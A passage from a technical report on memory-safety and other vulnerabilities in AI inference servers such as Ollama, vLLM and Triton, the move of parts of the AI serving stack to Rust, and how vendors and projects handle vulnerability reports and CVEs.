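3. It converted the data to four-byte numbers, using the number of elements from the header instead of the length of the data it had read.
4. It converted those numbers to the requested format and wrote them to a new model file.

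Go would normally have stopped the program when it tried to read past the end of the data. Ollama's source code from before the fix shows that the conversion bypassed this check in two ways. If the file already used four-byte numbers, the program called `unsafe.Slice`, which creates a slice of whatever length the developer specifies. For other formats, it called a conversion routine from a C library, which read as many elements as the header declared. Removing `unsafe.Slice` alone would not have fixed the flaw. Cyera blames Go's `unsafe` package, but its demonstration started from two-byte numbers and so used the C routine.

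The new model file then contained whatever had been next to the data in memory, such as other users' prompts or API keys. Ollama can upload models to other servers, so an attacker could collect the file that way.

Ollama listens on the loopback address by default, not on every network interface as Cyera wrote. Cyera counted about 300,000 Ollama servers exposed to the internet, and trackr.live's *Bleeding Llama* attributes the exposure to operators who change the default.

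Ollama 0.17.1 compares the number of elements with the actual size of the data before converting anything. Ollama's developers shared a proposed fix with Cyera on 25 February, but the CVE did not appear until 1 May. In the meantime, CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) described the same weakness under a different identifier and said no patch was available. Jeremy Brown, who reported it to CERT/CC, found it with the help of AI.

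Ollama has another flaw, a similar mistake in ordinary Go code. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-65315*, Ollama's GGUF metadata reader also accepts the lengths declared in a file without checking them, and reserves memory accordingly. A file smaller than one kilobyte can therefore crash the server, but the entry describes no data leak.

### Overflows in vLLM's GPU kernels

vLLM processes several users' requests together in a batch. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail* (2026), an integer overflow in one of its GPU kernels could give a user part or all of the result meant for someone else in the same batch.

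dparikh79's *[Bug] Fix integer overflow in activation_kernels.cu pointer arithmetic*, a proposed repair, explains that the kernel found a token's data by multiplying the token's position in the batch by the number of values per token, using 32-bit numbers. In the reported case, the batch had 149,911 tokens, with 2 × 14,336 values each. The product is about 4.3 billion, slightly more than 32 bits can hold. Positions at the end of the batch therefore wrapped round to the beginning, where the data could belong to another user, and the server reported no error.

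The repair prevented the overflow by using 64-bit numbers, as another kernel in the same file already did. A bounds check on the batch would not have caught this mistake, because the wrong position was still inside the batch's memory. dparikh79 also found the 32-bit pattern in three other files and left those for separate repairs. vLLM fixed the reported flaw in version 0.27.0.

A second vLLM flaw could expose old data in GPU memory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3403* (2026) explains that the code for GGUF models passed a 64-bit element count to a function that accepted only 32 bits. A matrix with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns has 2³² elements, a count that becomes zero when reduced to 32 bits. The kernel then writes nothing to the output, which still contains whatever was in that memory before, possibly data from another user's request. One related function avoided this problem because it fills its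 output with zeros first.

To exploit the second flaw, an attacker has to persuade an operator to load a malicious model. The old data then goes into the model's calculations instead of directly to the attacker. OSV lists the flaw as medium severity. Safe Rust would have prevented the exposure because it does not let a program read memory it has not yet filled.

### Android's results with memory-safe languages

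Google has prioritised memory-safe languages for new Android code since 2019, while leaving much of the old C and C++ in place. Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%* reports that their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 per cent over six years. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, put the share below 20 per cent for 2025. Because the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, their smaller share can't be explained only by people finding more flaws of other kinds.

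Vander Stoep, who works on Android at Google, also compared Android's Rust code with its C and C++ code. Android had about five million lines of Rust, about 4 per cent of it inside `unsafe` blocks. The Rust code had one known memory-safety flaw, which Google fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the C and C++ code. The exact ratio is unreliable because it depends on a single flaw and because researchers have had much longer to examine the older code, but the gap is too large for these problems to explain all of it.

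Rust does not seem to have slowed Google's developers down. Their Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than their C++ changes, and they rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Google did not assign the languages at random, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of project developers chose Rust for.

These results apply best to the parts of an AI server that do similar work to Android's system software, such as file parsers, tokenizers and network code. Much of that code is new, so the choice of language for new code may matter even more than it did for Android. The results are much weaker evidence about GPU kernels. Small AI projects may gain less than Google did, because they lack its reviewers, training in unsafe Rust and other protections.

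An attacker could not have used the buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust image library in Android, to corrupt other data. Android's memory allocator, Scudo, puts guard pages around large buffers, and a program that touches a guard page crashes.

### Cheaper alternatives to rewriting

Few projects can afford to rewrite a large C++ library, so developers also look for ways to make the existing code safer.

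Fuzzing means running a program on a huge number of automatically altered inputs and watching for failures. It works well with sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler adds to a test version of the program. An out-of-bounds write may cause no visible problem during a test, but AddressSanitizer, the best-known sanitizer, stops the program as soon as one happens. In rez0's *SafeTensors C++ Integer Overflow PoC*, it caught the safetensors reader's flaw at the first write past a 16-byte buffer. Both methods find mistakes only in code that the tests reach. The 2023 safetensors audit listed too few tests with hostile inputs among the ten problems it found.

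Hardened libraries replace risky operations with checked ones. *Use SafeInt for size arithmetic in CPU tensor operators to prevent overflow*, a change to ONNX Runtime, replaces ordinary multiplication with a C++ type that detects overflow, much like `checked_mul`. Developers have to apply such a type everywhere a size is calculated, and they can easily miss a place. In 2025, llama.cpp's developers fixed an overflow in their GGUF reader, but according to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-27940*, they missed other parts of the same file, where an attacker could still write at least 528 bytes past the end of a buffer. OSV's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) records another overflow, in the llama.cpp function that calculates a tensor's size.

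A server can also decode images and videos in a separate process that has no network connection, credentials or GPU. The process returns only the decoded pixels, so an attacker who takes it over gains little. The developers of Chromium, the browser behind Google Chrome, follow a "Rule of 2", which allows code to have at most two of three risky properties: handling untrusted input, using a memory-unsafe language and running with high privileges. They have replaced their parsers for PNG images, JSON and web fonts with Rust versions, which removes the second property.

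| Measure | When it works | Main cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with sanitizers | During testing | Computing time and people to examine the failures | Code that the tests do not reach |
| Checked arithmetic | In normal use | Changes to every size calculation | Calculations that developers overlook |
| Hardened allocator | In normal use | Some memory and speed | Errors that stay within one buffer |
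| Separate decoder process | In normal use | Copying data and managing another process | Flaws in the rest of the server |

### GRIEF and errors in valid memory

GRIEF, the fuzzer that found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, alters whole schedules of valid requests, whereas most fuzzers alter one input at a time. A schedule specifies what each client sends, when it sends it, and whether it later cancels the request or disconnects. GRIEF shifts the timing, adds or removes events, and joins parts of different schedules. It chooses which schedules to develop further partly by measuring delays and cache use.

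A wrong answer is harder to detect than a crash, because small rounding differences can change a language model's output. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule with random choices turned off and examines the first token that differs. Suppose a model answered "63" in the first run and "87" in the replay. GRIEF attributes the difference to rounding if both answers had almost the same probability in the replay, but treats it as a real fault if "63" was very unlikely.

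*Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* describes running GRIEF for eight hours on each server. The paper states a total of 15 findings, but its breakdown adds up to 13.

| Effect | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request corrupts another's data | 5 | 2 | 7 of 7 |
| One request delays others severely | 2 | 2 | 2 of 4 |
| The server crashes or hangs | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

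The paper examines one case of each kind. In the first, a request could pick up cached data left over from another request. A model that correctly answered 87 to a school arithmetic problem answered 63 in all ten trials when the attacker's request ran alongside. Three unrelated attack prompts produced identical output, so the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave.

In the second case, eight clients shared a vLLM server with one attacker, who never had more than one request running. The clients normally waited about 12 milliseconds for the first token of an answer. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first token, typically after about 19 seconds. In the third case, a mixture of valid requests made SGLang's record of the loaded adapters differ from the adapters in use, and an internal check shut the server down.

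All three are logic errors, and a Rust compiler would probably have accepted the same designs. The cache fault resembles a use after free, but the server divides up the cache memory itself, so neither the language nor an ordinary sanitizer can detect that a block now belongs to a different request. Conventional fuzzers are still needed to find memory errors like Bleeding Llama, because GRIEF sends only valid requests and those errors often require a malformed file.

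## Rust in tokenizers, serving software and GPU kernels

Rust prevents most memory errors, but only in code written in Rust. Much of the Rust in the AI software stack replaced Python, which was already memory-safe, and runs on top of older C++ and CUDA code. Developers usually made the change for speed. The main exception is a recent project that applies Rust's ownership rules to GPU kernels.

### Tokenizers and file readers

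Hugging Face's tokenizers library and OpenAI's tiktoken both have a Rust core and a Python interface, and both projects advertise their speed. Many models use byte-pair encoding, in which the tokenizer starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a list learned from sample text. It might join "l" and "o" into "lo", then "lo" and "w" into "low". A long prompt needs thousands of these steps, and Python is slow at them.

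Writing tokenizers in Rust also makes sense for security, because they process text from every user and llama.cpp's C++ tokenizer has had a memory flaw. Transformers uses Hugging Face's Rust tokenizers by default for most models.

Hugging Face created safetensors for safety, mainly to replace pickle. A safetensors reader written in Python would have achieved that too, but Rust adds protection against malformed files, such as the one that made a C++ reader write past the end of a buffer. After the Rust library checks a file, PyTorch takes over the tensors and runs the calculations in C++ and CUDA.

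### Serving front ends

The front end of an inference server receives web requests, tokenizes the text, passes the tokens to an engine that runs the model on the GPU, and converts the engine's output back into text. Most front ends have been written in Python, whose standard version has a global interpreter lock that lets only one thread in a process run Python code at a time. PyTorch's *SMG* explains that tokenization became a bottleneck in vLLM and SGLang as GPUs got faster. Both engines used tokenizers written in Rust or C++ but called them through Python, so the lock still slowed tokenization.

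Simo Lin and Chang Su of the LightSeek Foundation created the Shepherd Model Gateway (SMG) to tokenize text, prepare images, extract tool calls from a model's output and store chat histories in Rust instead of Python. SMG exchanges tokens over gRPC with vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, which still use Python, C++ and CUDA. Operators have to install SMG separately. Its developers name Google Cloud, Oracle Cloud, Alibaba Cloud and Together AI as production users, which is the strongest evidence of adoption for any of the new front ends.

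SMG's benchmark included 1,082 comparisons of gRPC and ordinary HTTP on NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The two performed about equally with one request at a time, but gRPC delivered about 8 per cent more output with 256 simultaneous requests. The largest gap was for a 70-billion-parameter model with 7,800-token prompts, where gRPC delivered 1,150 tokens per second and HTTP delivered 327. These results don't show how much Rust contributed, because gRPC's compact messages would help a Python gateway too.

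NVIDIA's Dynamo uses a Rust front end by default, according to NVIDIA's list of supported features, but users can choose a Python chat processor instead. Dynamo's router is also in Rust, and NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.2.0* (2026) announced a separate Rust package for tokenizers. The models run in vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM, as they do behind SMG. The names of Dynamo's Rust packages can mislead, since NVIDIA describes one of them as a set of CUDA kernels.

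NVIDIA is also developing a Rust version of the program that connects Dynamo to vLLM. The company calls the Rust version a development preview, leaves it out of ordinary builds and recommends the Python version to anyone who wants all of vLLM's features.

vLLM's own Rust front end started as a separate project, Inferact's *vllm-frontend-rs*, at a company founded by vLLM developers. It handles web requests in Rust and communicates with the Python engine through ZeroMQ. vLLM added it as an experiment in version 0.22.0, and by version 0.26.0 it could also handle video and audio. Operators have to turn it on with an environment variable. vLLM's *Rust Frontend (experimental)*, a guide for people who run vLLM on Apple computers, describes it as an optional replacement for the Python serving layer.

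In *Enable Rust frontend (VLLM_USE_RUST_FRONTEND=1)*, chunfangamd, andyluo7 and haic0 (June 2026) proposed using vLLM's Rust front end in a benchmark. They expected it to shorten the wait for the first token but not to raise throughput, because it leaves the GPU kernels and the cache unchanged. Its effect on security is limited for the same reason, since the overflows in vLLM's GPU kernels could have exposed users' data with either front end.

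### LiteLLM's staged move

LiteLLM's gateway was written entirely in Python until 2026. In June, LiteLLM (2026) announced that it would move the gateway to Rust in stages, mainly to reduce memory use and keep it within limits. Under heavy load, the operating system sometimes shut down gateways that ran out of memory.

In the first stage, the developers move only translation to Rust. A Rust library converts a user's request into the provider's format and converts the reply back, while Python still opens the connections, reads the keys and writes to the database. Before switching a provider to Rust, the developers test that both versions give identical output. In later stages, they move the router and then the whole server. Customers' own Python plugins will continue to run in a separate process.

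In LiteLLM's benchmark, the Rust gateway handled 6,782 requests per second and used at most 32 MB of memory, compared with 453 requests and 359 MB for the Python version. In a separate test, the Rust gateway added 0.05 milliseconds to each request, compared with 7.5 for the Python version. Both tests measured only request forwarding, not the other work a production gateway does. A language model can take seconds to answer, so few people would notice a saving of seven milliseconds. The lower memory use matters more to a company that runs many copies of the gateway.

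The work is behind the original schedule:

| Part of the gateway | Date planned in June 2026 | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OCR, which extracts text from images of documents | 15 August | In Rust by default since a September test release |
| Chat requests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's formats | From 1 September | In Python in the standard server |
| Router | 15 September | In Rust since 11 November |
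| Whole server | 1 December | In development, with no ready-made container image |

LiteLLM's router decides which provider or copy of a model should receive a request, and when to retry. LiteLLM moved the router to Rust in version 1.110.0 and deleted more than 50,000 lines of old code. But Python still does most of the request handling. LiteLLM's *Rust AI Gateway* lists only two types of request that the standard server handles in Rust: OCR, and audio transcription through Amazon Bedrock.

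In October, LiteLLM's developers prioritized requests in Anthropic's format and promised to handle common ones fully in Rust by 1 December. Version 1.95 had offered a Rust option for these requests, but the standard server now handles them in Python again. Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026) lists a 4 December development version that added sign-in, logging and monitoring to the Rust server.

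### Engines in Rust

Some projects have put more of the engine into Rust. Hugging Face's candle is a machine learning framework similar in purpose to PyTorch, and Eric Buehler's mistral.rs is an inference engine. They avoid Python and much of PyTorch's C++ but still depend on CUDA kernels and NVIDIA's libraries to use NVIDIA GPUs. rvLLM, an independent Rust project modelled on vLLM, accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so developers can try it with existing applications.

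Candle has the best evidence of production use. Hugging Face uses it in Text Embeddings Inference, its server for models that convert text into lists of numbers for search. vLLM's Semantic Router, which chooses a model for each request, uses an image encoder built on candle. Its developers had to track down a mismatch in the encoder's results, a common problem when developers reimplement a model in another framework. There is less public evidence of production use for mistral.rs and rvLLM, and their compatibility with existing applications does not show that anyone relies on them.

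### How cuTile Rust applies ownership to a GPU

A GPU kernel runs as thousands of threads at once, and the program that starts it normally passes it raw memory addresses. Rust's ownership checks therefore stop where the kernel begins. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) describes cuTile Rust, an NVIDIA system that extends the checks into the kernel.

The system works on tiles, which are fixed-size blocks of an array. The programmer writes a kernel as if one thread handled each tile, and the compiler divides the work among the GPU's real threads. Suppose a program adds two arrays of 1,024 numbers:

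1. The program splits the output array into eight pieces of 128 numbers.
2. cuTile Rust starts eight copies of the kernel and gives each one exclusive permission to write to one piece. All the copies can read both input arrays, but none can change them.
3. Each copy loads the matching 128 numbers from each input, adds them and stores the results in its own piece.
4. The program gets the arrays back when the kernel has finished. Until then, Rust's ownership rules prevent it from using the output.

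In most other tile languages, the programmer specifies where each result goes. Elibol and colleagues describe a kernel that rearranges the output of a model's attention heads, which process the text in parallel. The code specifying where to write left out the head's number, so copies of the kernel working on different heads wrote to the same place. The kernel still compiled and ran, but at least 98 per cent of the output numbers were wrong, and about 8 per cent changed from one run to the next. In safe cuTile code, each copy stores its result in its own piece of the output, so the programmer has no head number to leave out.

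One copy can also own several pieces, which makes matrix multiplication faster because the copy can reuse data it has already loaded. For example, four copies might split a four-by-four grid of pieces, each owning one row, so every piece still has exactly one owner.

### What the proof covers

Elibol and colleagues prove that kernels in safe cuTile Rust have no data races. For arrays, the argument considers any two operations that use the same memory, at least one of which is a write:

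- **Different copies of the kernel performed them.** This is impossible, because a copy can write only to its own pieces. No other copy can use those pieces, and the read-only inputs never overlap with them.
- **The same copy performed them.** Both operations must then use the copy's own output, and the compiler adds markers that force them to happen in the right order.

The proof assumes that the software beneath the kernel works correctly, including cuTile's compiler, NVIDIA's lower-level compiler and the CUDA software that runs the result. The standard Rust compiler checks the kernel's types, but cuTile's compiler generates the GPU code from the original source when the program first runs the kernel. A mistake in that compiler or its supporting layer, which together have about 50,000 lines of Rust, could break a guarantee despite the proof.

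The compiler cannot always prove that a kernel stays within an array's bounds, because the array's size may be unknown until the program runs. cuTile Rust therefore removes the checks it can prove unnecessary and performs the others as early as possible:

| Where the check happens | Matrix multiplication | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere, because the compiler proves it unnecessary | 1 | 3 |
| Once, before the kernel starts | 3 | 2 |
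| Inside the kernel, each time it enters the inner loop | 0 | 4 |
| At every access | 0 | 0 |

The two kernels took 17 and 22 per cent longer with every check at the access than without checks. Moving the checks removed the slowdown for matrix multiplication and reduced it to 2 per cent for attention.

These rules would have helped only partly with the vLLM overflow that could mix up users' results. A cuTile programmer gives a tile's coordinates and does not have to calculate its position in memory, the step that vLLM's code got wrong. But every copy of the kernel can read all of a shared input, so if the programmer requested the wrong tile within the array, the kernel could still read another user's data without an error.

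### Grout's speed and its unsafe code

Grout is an engine that Hugging Face and NVIDIA developed with cuTile Rust to run Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Elibol and colleagues compared it with vLLM and SGLang on a consumer GPU, the RTX 5090, and a data-centre GPU, the B200.

| Test | Grout | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 4-billion-weight model: highest output speed | 170.9 tokens/s | 164.3 tokens/s | 166.2 tokens/s |
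| RTX 5090: output speed for an answer of 8,192 tokens | 154.7 tokens/s | 151.3 tokens/s | 154.3 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090: time to read a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 318.5 ms | 404.6 ms | 432.8 ms |
| B200, 32-billion-weight model: highest output speed | 81.6 tokens/s | 78.8 tokens/s | 77.7 tokens/s |
| B200: output speed for an answer of 8,192 tokens | 80.1 tokens/s | 77.5 tokens/s | 76.5 tokens/s |
| B200: time to read a prompt of 8,192 tokens | 513.8 ms | 491.6 ms | 507.1 ms |

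The output speeds are close partly because all three engines spend most of their time waiting for the GPU to read the model's weights from memory. Reading a prompt involves more calculation, so it is a better test of the kernels. Grout was clearly faster at this on the RTX 5090, but slightly slower on the B200, for which vLLM and SGLang have hand-tuned attention kernels.

The comparison covers only one request at a time. Unlike Grout, vLLM and SGLang are designed to serve many users at once. The measurements also predate some safety fixes to the part of cuTile Rust that runs on the CPU, so the current version may perform slightly differently.

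Grout has 25 kernels, 22 of them written entirely in safe Rust. The other three contain six one-line unsafe blocks, because they divide the output in ways cuTile's safe interface does not support. When the developers converted 12 older unsafe kernels to safe versions, the output was identical, output speed changed by less than 0.2 per cent, and prompt-reading time changed by less than 1 per cent.

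But the count of unsafe blocks excludes the code that runs Grout's largest matrix multiplications, which use most of the model's weights. Grout, like vLLM and SGLang, sends these to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library, and Rust does not check what happens inside it. cuTile Rust could replace cuBLAS in principle. On the B200, its matrix multiplication reached 98 per cent of cuBLAS's speed in a test with large square matrices.

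A safe engine that serves many users would be harder to build. cuTile Rust still needs unsafe code when the data determine where a kernel writes and the program cannot divide the output in advance. vLLM assigns blocks of cache memory to requests as they arrive, so its cache code would probably need some unsafe code.

### Does Rust make these programs more secure?

The benefit of Rust depends mostly on what it replaces. Moving LiteLLM from Python to Rust will remove few memory errors. Replacing C++ or CUDA code, including the image and video decoders that Python servers rely on, removes more.

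| Project | What still runs outside Rust | Default? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| tokenizers and tiktoken | The Python programs that call them | tokenizers is, in Transformers | Speed |
| safetensors | PyTorch or another framework | Yes, in Transformers | Safe file format, with fast loading |
| Dynamo's front end | The inference engines | Yes | Speed, with one change for security |
| vLLM's front end | The Python engine and GPU kernels | No | Speed |
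| SMG | The inference engines | Separate program | Speed |
| LiteLLM | Most request handling | For the router, OCR and one audio service | Memory use and speed |
| cuTile Rust | NVIDIA's compiler and GPU software | Optional in candle and mistral.rs | Safety without a loss of speed |

Dynamo's one security change replaced torch.load in the code that processes images for TensorRT-LLM. The new version loads tensors with safetensors and decodes images and other media in the Rust front end. NVIDIA said it wanted to eliminate the risk that an attacker could run code. Most of the security benefit probably comes from removing pickle, which the developers could have done in Python.

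The same release fixed problems in Dynamo's existing Rust code. Its media fetcher, which downloads images from addresses that users supply, needed better protection against server-side request forgery. An attacker could supply a permitted address that redirected to an internal one. An attacker could also use DNS rebinding, in which a domain name resolves to a harmless address when the server checks it and to an internal address when the server connects. Dynamo's developers added lists of forbidden addresses, which the fetcher applies when it looks up a name. They had to fix the Rust and Python fetchers separately, and vLLM's developers will have to duplicate work in a similar way as long as they maintain two front ends.

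Other fixes addressed availability problems that Rust's ownership rules don't prevent. Dynamo's Rust code panicked when a network connection closed unexpectedly, which aborted the task in progress. A queue without a size limit could use up the server's memory.

Rust also does not prevent most of the kinds of security problems LiteLLM had in 2026. Its announcements include a login bypass, a command injection flaw, secrets exposed in logs and a compromised release. The move to Rust could even preserve some flaws, because the developers test whether the new code gives the same output as the old. For example, a faithful translation of the MCP login that accepted any text as a token would keep that flaw.

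## How vendors and projects handle reported vulnerabilities

Researchers find flaws in AI software whatever language its developers use. A large vendor usually has a product security incident response team (PSIRT) to receive their reports, while an open-source project may have only a few maintainers. Both normally ask researchers to report privately and respect an embargo, a period in which nobody publishes details, so that a fix can be ready before attackers learn about the flaw.

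### From report to patch: the Triton flaws

On 15 May 2025, Wiz privately reported a chain of flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day. After acknowledging a report, a vendor triages it by trying to reproduce the problem, deciding whether it is a vulnerability and rating its severity.

Triage is harder when flaws are dangerous mainly in combination, as they were in NVIDIA's Triton server. Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python, passes data between two processes through shared memory. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an oversized request produced an error message containing the private name of that memory region. Another feature let users name a shared memory region for their own data, and Triton did not check whether the name belonged to one of its internal regions. An attacker without an account could therefore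 read and change the backend's internal data, and potentially take over the server. Someone who saw only the error message might have dismissed it as a minor leak.

NVIDIA assigned three CVE identifiers to the chain. It published patches and a security bulletin on 4 August, 81 days after the report. Users had to upgrade both the server and the Python backend to version 25.07. Wiz published its account the same day but left out details of the final step. The public record for one of the flaws, CVE-2025-23319, appeared on 6 August, according to GCVE (2025).

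Other Triton reports took different lengths of time to become public. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server LoadFromSharedMemory Out-Of-Bounds Read Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) came out 43 days after the report to NVIDIA. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server EVBufferToJson Uncaught Exception Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2026), about a flaw that could crash the server, came out 138 days after the report. NVIDIA may have released the patches before these advisories were published.

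### From advisory to attack: LMDeploy

Operators learn from an advisory that they need to upgrade, but attackers can also use it to learn where to look. In April 2026, someone attacked a decoy LMDeploy server about 12.5 hours after an advisory for CVE-2026-33626 appeared in GitHub's main listing. The times below come from *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) by Sysdig, the security company that ran the decoy.

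| Time in April 2026 (UTC) | Event | Time until the first recorded attack |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April, 15:09 | Advisory appears in LMDeploy's own repository | 84 hours 26 minutes |
| 20 April, 21:16 | NVD creates an entry | 30 hours 19 minutes |
| 21 April, 15:04 | Advisory appears in GitHub's main listing | 12 hours 31 minutes |
| 22 April, 03:35 | Attack on the decoy | – |

Sysdig counts from the main listing because advisories in individual repositories are hard to search. But any operator or attacker watching LMDeploy's repository had three and a half days. The true delay could also be shorter than Sysdig's figure, because Sysdig set up the decoy only after the advisory was published and could have missed earlier attacks elsewhere.

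The flaw was a server-side request forgery in the way LMDeploy fetched images. In eight minutes, the attacker used it to look for cloud credentials, databases and other services behind the server.

Sysdig found no public attack code at the time. The advisory named the affected file and setting and described the missing check, which was enough to work out an attack. Sysdig argues that a language model could now do this from such a description, but it gives no evidence that this attacker used one. Vaguer advisories would help only a little, because anyone can compare an open-source program's code before and after a fix.

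Monthly updates are too slow for attacks like this. Operators who could not upgrade to LMDeploy 0.12.3 immediately could limit the damage by restricting the server's outgoing connections. They could also require a session token for the cloud provider's metadata service, which an attacker could not obtain through this flaw.

### Who may assign a CVE

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can issue a CVE identifier. CNAs include vendors such as NVIDIA, open-source projects, security companies and national response teams. Each has a defined scope, such as its own products or the flaws its researchers discover.

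The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root directs another CNA to assign an identifier within a further 72 hours.

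Many small AI projects are not CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs). Their developers, or a researcher whose report they have ignored, can request a CVE identifier from MITRE, the CNA of last resort. MITRE assigns the identifier but leaves the researcher and the developers to coordinate the fix.

Under the rules, CNAs should assign an identifier even if no fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one when the decision is unclear. Once a CNA has made an identifier public, it should publish the full record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

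The rules tell CNAs to generally treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, but allow an exception for defaults that are "consistently well-documented and widely-known". A vendor and its critics can easily disagree about whether a warning in the documentation is enough for the exception, as they did over Ray's missing login.

### How a vendor disputes a CVE

A vendor that disagrees with a CVE can challenge whether the vulnerability exists, whether it deserves an identifier, or what the record says about it. The process has several stages:

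1. The vendor contacts the CNA that assigned the identifier and tries to settle the matter.
2. If they cannot agree, the vendor takes the dispute to the Root responsible for that CNA, which for many CNAs is MITRE.
3. The record can then stay as it is, change, or gain a "disputed" tag with an explanation. The CNA can also reject it, for example if it turns out that there was no vulnerability.
4. A party that is still unhappy can appeal to a higher level. In an older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, the last stage is a Council of Roots, which expects to hear very few cases.

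Disputing a CVE record rarely gets it removed. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* looked at about 40,000 records labelled 2025 and found 120 with the disputed tag and 85 that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) had rejected after publication.

Researchers can also challenge a vendor's refusal. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, are their own CNA. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (bagder), described a reporter who appealed to MITRE after the developers decided a flaw did not merit a CVE. In another case, recorded in the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, a CNA acting for a researcher disputed a vendor's handling of a report and eventually published the record itself.

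Withdrawn advisories can still appear in vulnerability listings. GitLab's *PyTorch* page includes one about PyTorch's functions for running code on other machines, with a note that it "describes known functionality". Corgea, a security company, still lists it as CVE-2024-7804, with "withdrawn" in the title and a severity score of 9.8. Sorting that list by severity puts it above the real flaw in PyTorch's weights-only loader, which scores 8.8.

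### What the policies promise

NVIDIA, vLLM and PyTorch all accept private reports, but they differ in how much they say about what happens next.

| | NVIDIA | vLLM | PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who handles reports | A company PSIRT | A team of four named people | Maintainers, through GitHub's private form |
| Commitment on speed | "Appropriate resources" for each report | Keep the gap between disclosure and release short | Do their best to fix problems quickly |
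| Secrecy | Bounty participants need written permission to publish | Private fixes for the most serious flaws | Refers researchers to Meta's disclosure policy |

NVIDIA's *PSIRT Policies*, dated February 2022, describes the team's goal as minimising customers' risk. The company also works with Intigriti, a platform that connects companies with independent researchers. NVIDIA has a private programme that pays for flaws in its products and an unpaid one that covers all its systems. Under its bounty terms, NVIDIA decides when a participant may publish, so a researcher who thinks a fix is taking too long cannot publish to press for a faster one without breaking the agreement.

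NVIDIA does more than the two open-source projects to help customers act on its advisories. Since October 2025, it has published an initial set of bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response* also describes VEX files, which state that a flaw does not affect a product. For example, a scanner may flag an old library in a container even though NVIDIA has already patched the library, and the VEX file lets the customer dismiss the alert.

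vLLM's team is much smaller. The documentation for version 0.8.2 of vLLM named two people, and vLLM's *Vulnerability Management* now names four. They examine reports, work with maintainers on a fix and write the advisory. They set no deadline for any of these steps.

Under vLLM's security policy, the team handles a flaw according to its severity. The critical level is mainly for flaws that let a remote attacker take control without an account or any help from a user. The team normally rates such a flaw high instead if the attack works only in a multi-machine cluster or needs access to a private network. Developers prepare fixes for critical and high flaws in private. They fix moderate and low ones in public because those flaws do not allow code execution or a serious data breach, and more people can then review the work.

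Fixing flaws in public saves effort, but it is risky when an attacker can combine them. vLLM's policy gives information leaks as an example of low severity, but both the attack on Triton and the video attack on vLLM used information leaked by an error message. The vLLM team can make exceptions, so it could fix such a leak privately if it recognised in time that an attacker could combine it with another flaw.

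Some organisations hear about serious vLLM flaws a few days early so that they can release fixes at the same time. *Security pre-notification policy for vLLM project* (Sidhpurwala, 2025) limited this early notice to distributors of open-source operating systems. By June 2026, companies that run vLLM could also apply if they had a large deployment, an established security team or a record of contributing to the project. The vLLM team may drop a member that publishes a fix or other information early. A small company that runs a single vLLM server is unlikely to qualify, so it has to react after the advisory is published, when attackers can read it too.

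PyTorch puts more effort into defining what is not a vulnerability. Its policy excludes harm from untrusted models, exposed distributed features and hostile inputs. These exclusions save maintainers from repeatedly arguing about the same design decisions. But the developers also state in the policy that, to their knowledge, the weights-only loader is secure, so a report of a file that gets past it is legitimate.

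Bounty platforms do part of the triage for open-source projects. One of them, huntr, pays researchers who find flaws in open-source AI software. Of eight vLLM reports listed on the site, dated between February 2025 and March 2026, only one had led to a CVE. Three were marked "not applicable", and one each was marked spam, duplicate, informative and pending. At least six of the eight reports claimed code execution in their titles. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates how many reports may need checking to find one real flaw.

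Ollama's proposed fix for Bleeding Llama came two months before the CVE. During that gap, scanners that match software versions against CVE records could not flag the vulnerability, which is why a fix and its CVE should appear together.

### Unanswered reports and incomplete fixes

In March 2026, a researcher found that PyTorch's function for loading exported models could fall back to unrestricted pickle, with no setting to prevent it. The researcher proposed a fix in a public pull request and reported the flaw to the vulnerability database VulDB on 7 March (ez-lbz (2026), in *Submit #774681*). VulDB approved the submission two weeks later. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026), published on 22 March, notes that the project "has not reacted yet".

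The researcher and the project both contributed to this failure. Under PyTorch's policy, researchers should report vulnerabilities privately. The researcher instead opened a public pull request, which revealed the flaw to attackers at once. Maintainers could also easily overlook it among the many pull requests they receive. The project did not reply, which left users with a public flaw and no advice.

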